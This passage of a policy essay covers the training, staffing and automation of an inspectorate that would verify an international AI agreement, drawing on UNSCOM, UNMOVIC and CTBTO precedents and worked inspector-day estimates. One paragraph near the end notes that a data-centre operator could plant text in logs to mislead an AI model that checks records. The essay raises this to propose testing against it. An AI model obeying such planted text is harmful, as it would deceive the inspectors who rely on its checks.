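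The other four weeks would lose most of their value without a treaty. They cover treaty law, seals and the final mock inspection, where trainees practise dealing with a reluctant host state. A government that doubts there will ever be a treaty could teach the first eight weeks as a course for auditors and export-control staff, and keep the rest for people who join the roster. It would then pay for treaty-specific training only for people who might use it.

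Reference runs and measured error rates would also be useful without a treaty, because any regulator that sets a threshold for training runs needs to know how accurately anyone can estimate a run's size. A mock data centre would be harder to justify, although security teams could use it to practise investigating a break-in.

This reply does not account for the trainees' own time. Someone who gives up a year of a career in AI research to train for a job that never appears cannot get that year back. Courses that people can attend while keeping their jobs, like those of the CTBTO, limit the loss.

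### If an agreement comes early

Governments might also reach an agreement before anyone is ready to verify it, perhaps after an accident that frightens several of them at once. Inspectors in Iraq were similarly unprepared in 1991, when UNSCOM had its first team in the country within two months of being set up. Its chief inspectors received three days of training in Bahrain, and everyone else learned on the job. UNMOVIC's later review still credits UNSCOM with remarkable early progress, so untrained experts can achieve a good deal, especially when there are declared weapons to count and destroy.

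They also had the right to go anywhere in a defeated country, which AI inspectors may not get. When the Acronym Institute argued for a permanent body to investigate biological weapons, it said that hastily assembled inspectors would have uneven training and no experience of working together. It expected delays, clumsiness and suspicions of bias. A government that had reluctantly accepted AI inspectors could use any of these problems as a reason to send them home.

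It is practical to start with the verification tasks that need the least training. Experienced data-centre technicians could probably learn to count chips, seal servers and confirm that a site is switched off in about five weeks, the length of UNMOVIC's early courses. The agreement could require declarations and chip counts in its first months. Limits that depend on re-running AI training could wait until there were analysts to check them.

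Negotiators could also allow time for training between ratification and entry into force. The nuclear test ban will enter into force 180 days after the last required state ratifies it. If an AI agreement had the same gap, an existing school could teach two consecutive twelve-week courses. This would produce 34 inspectors with six instructors and one class at a time, or 136 with 24 instructors and four classes at a time. The priority before an agreement is therefore to build up a supply of instructors. They are cheaper to keep than a full inspectorate, and each pilot class should release two or three of its best graduates to help teach the next.

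If no school exists when the agreement is signed, 180 days would be too short. Just writing the task list and finding instructors would take ten months on the schedule above. A government could work faster in a crisis, but it would be choosing what to teach and whom to hire when a mistake would do the most harm.

### Automated monitoring

Sensors and software may take over much of the work. The CTBTO already relies heavily on both in its worldwide monitoring network. In 2025 its member states agreed to let a newer program produce the first draft of its list of events. The program uses statistical methods to identify earthquakes and explosions in the raw signals, and human analysts still review the draft.

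More than 130 of the CTBTO's stations also needed maintenance or technical support that year. The network that carries their data was available 96.6 per cent of the time, short of its 99.5 per cent target, mainly because of power cuts and building work at some sites. An AI inspectorate would have to consider whether the operator had caused each such gap in the data from a data centre.

The number of inspectors automation would save depends largely on how often it raises false alarms. In a hypothetical system of 100 data centres without power meters, a team of four visits each site twice a year for five days. That takes 4,000 inspector-days, or 40 inspectors if each spends 100 days a year in the field. With a meter at every site, routine visits are cut to one a year. If each meter raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of days, there will be 365 false alarms a year. If headquarters can explain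 nine out of ten by telephone and sends a team of four for five days to check each of the rest, the inspectorate needs about 2,700 inspector-days, or 27 inspectors, about a third fewer than without meters. At a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, it would need 42 inspectors, slightly more than without meters.

AI models could also help with the desk work. A current model could probably find the two overlapping entries in the log exercise within seconds. But a state might refuse to let a rival's model check its records, and an operator could insert text in a log to mislead the model. The inspectorate would have to use a model that both sides had examined, run it on its own computers, and test it with planted violations, as it tests its staff.

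Automation would therefore change what inspectors need to learn before it removed the need for them. Fewer people might be needed to count servers once meters and chip counters have proved reliable against operators who try to cheat, but the inspectorate would need more people who can tell whether a meter has been bypassed or an alarm signals a real problem. A programme can allow for this by keeping its first classes small, hiring on five-year contracts rather than for life, and reviewing the size of each intake when it reviews the task list.
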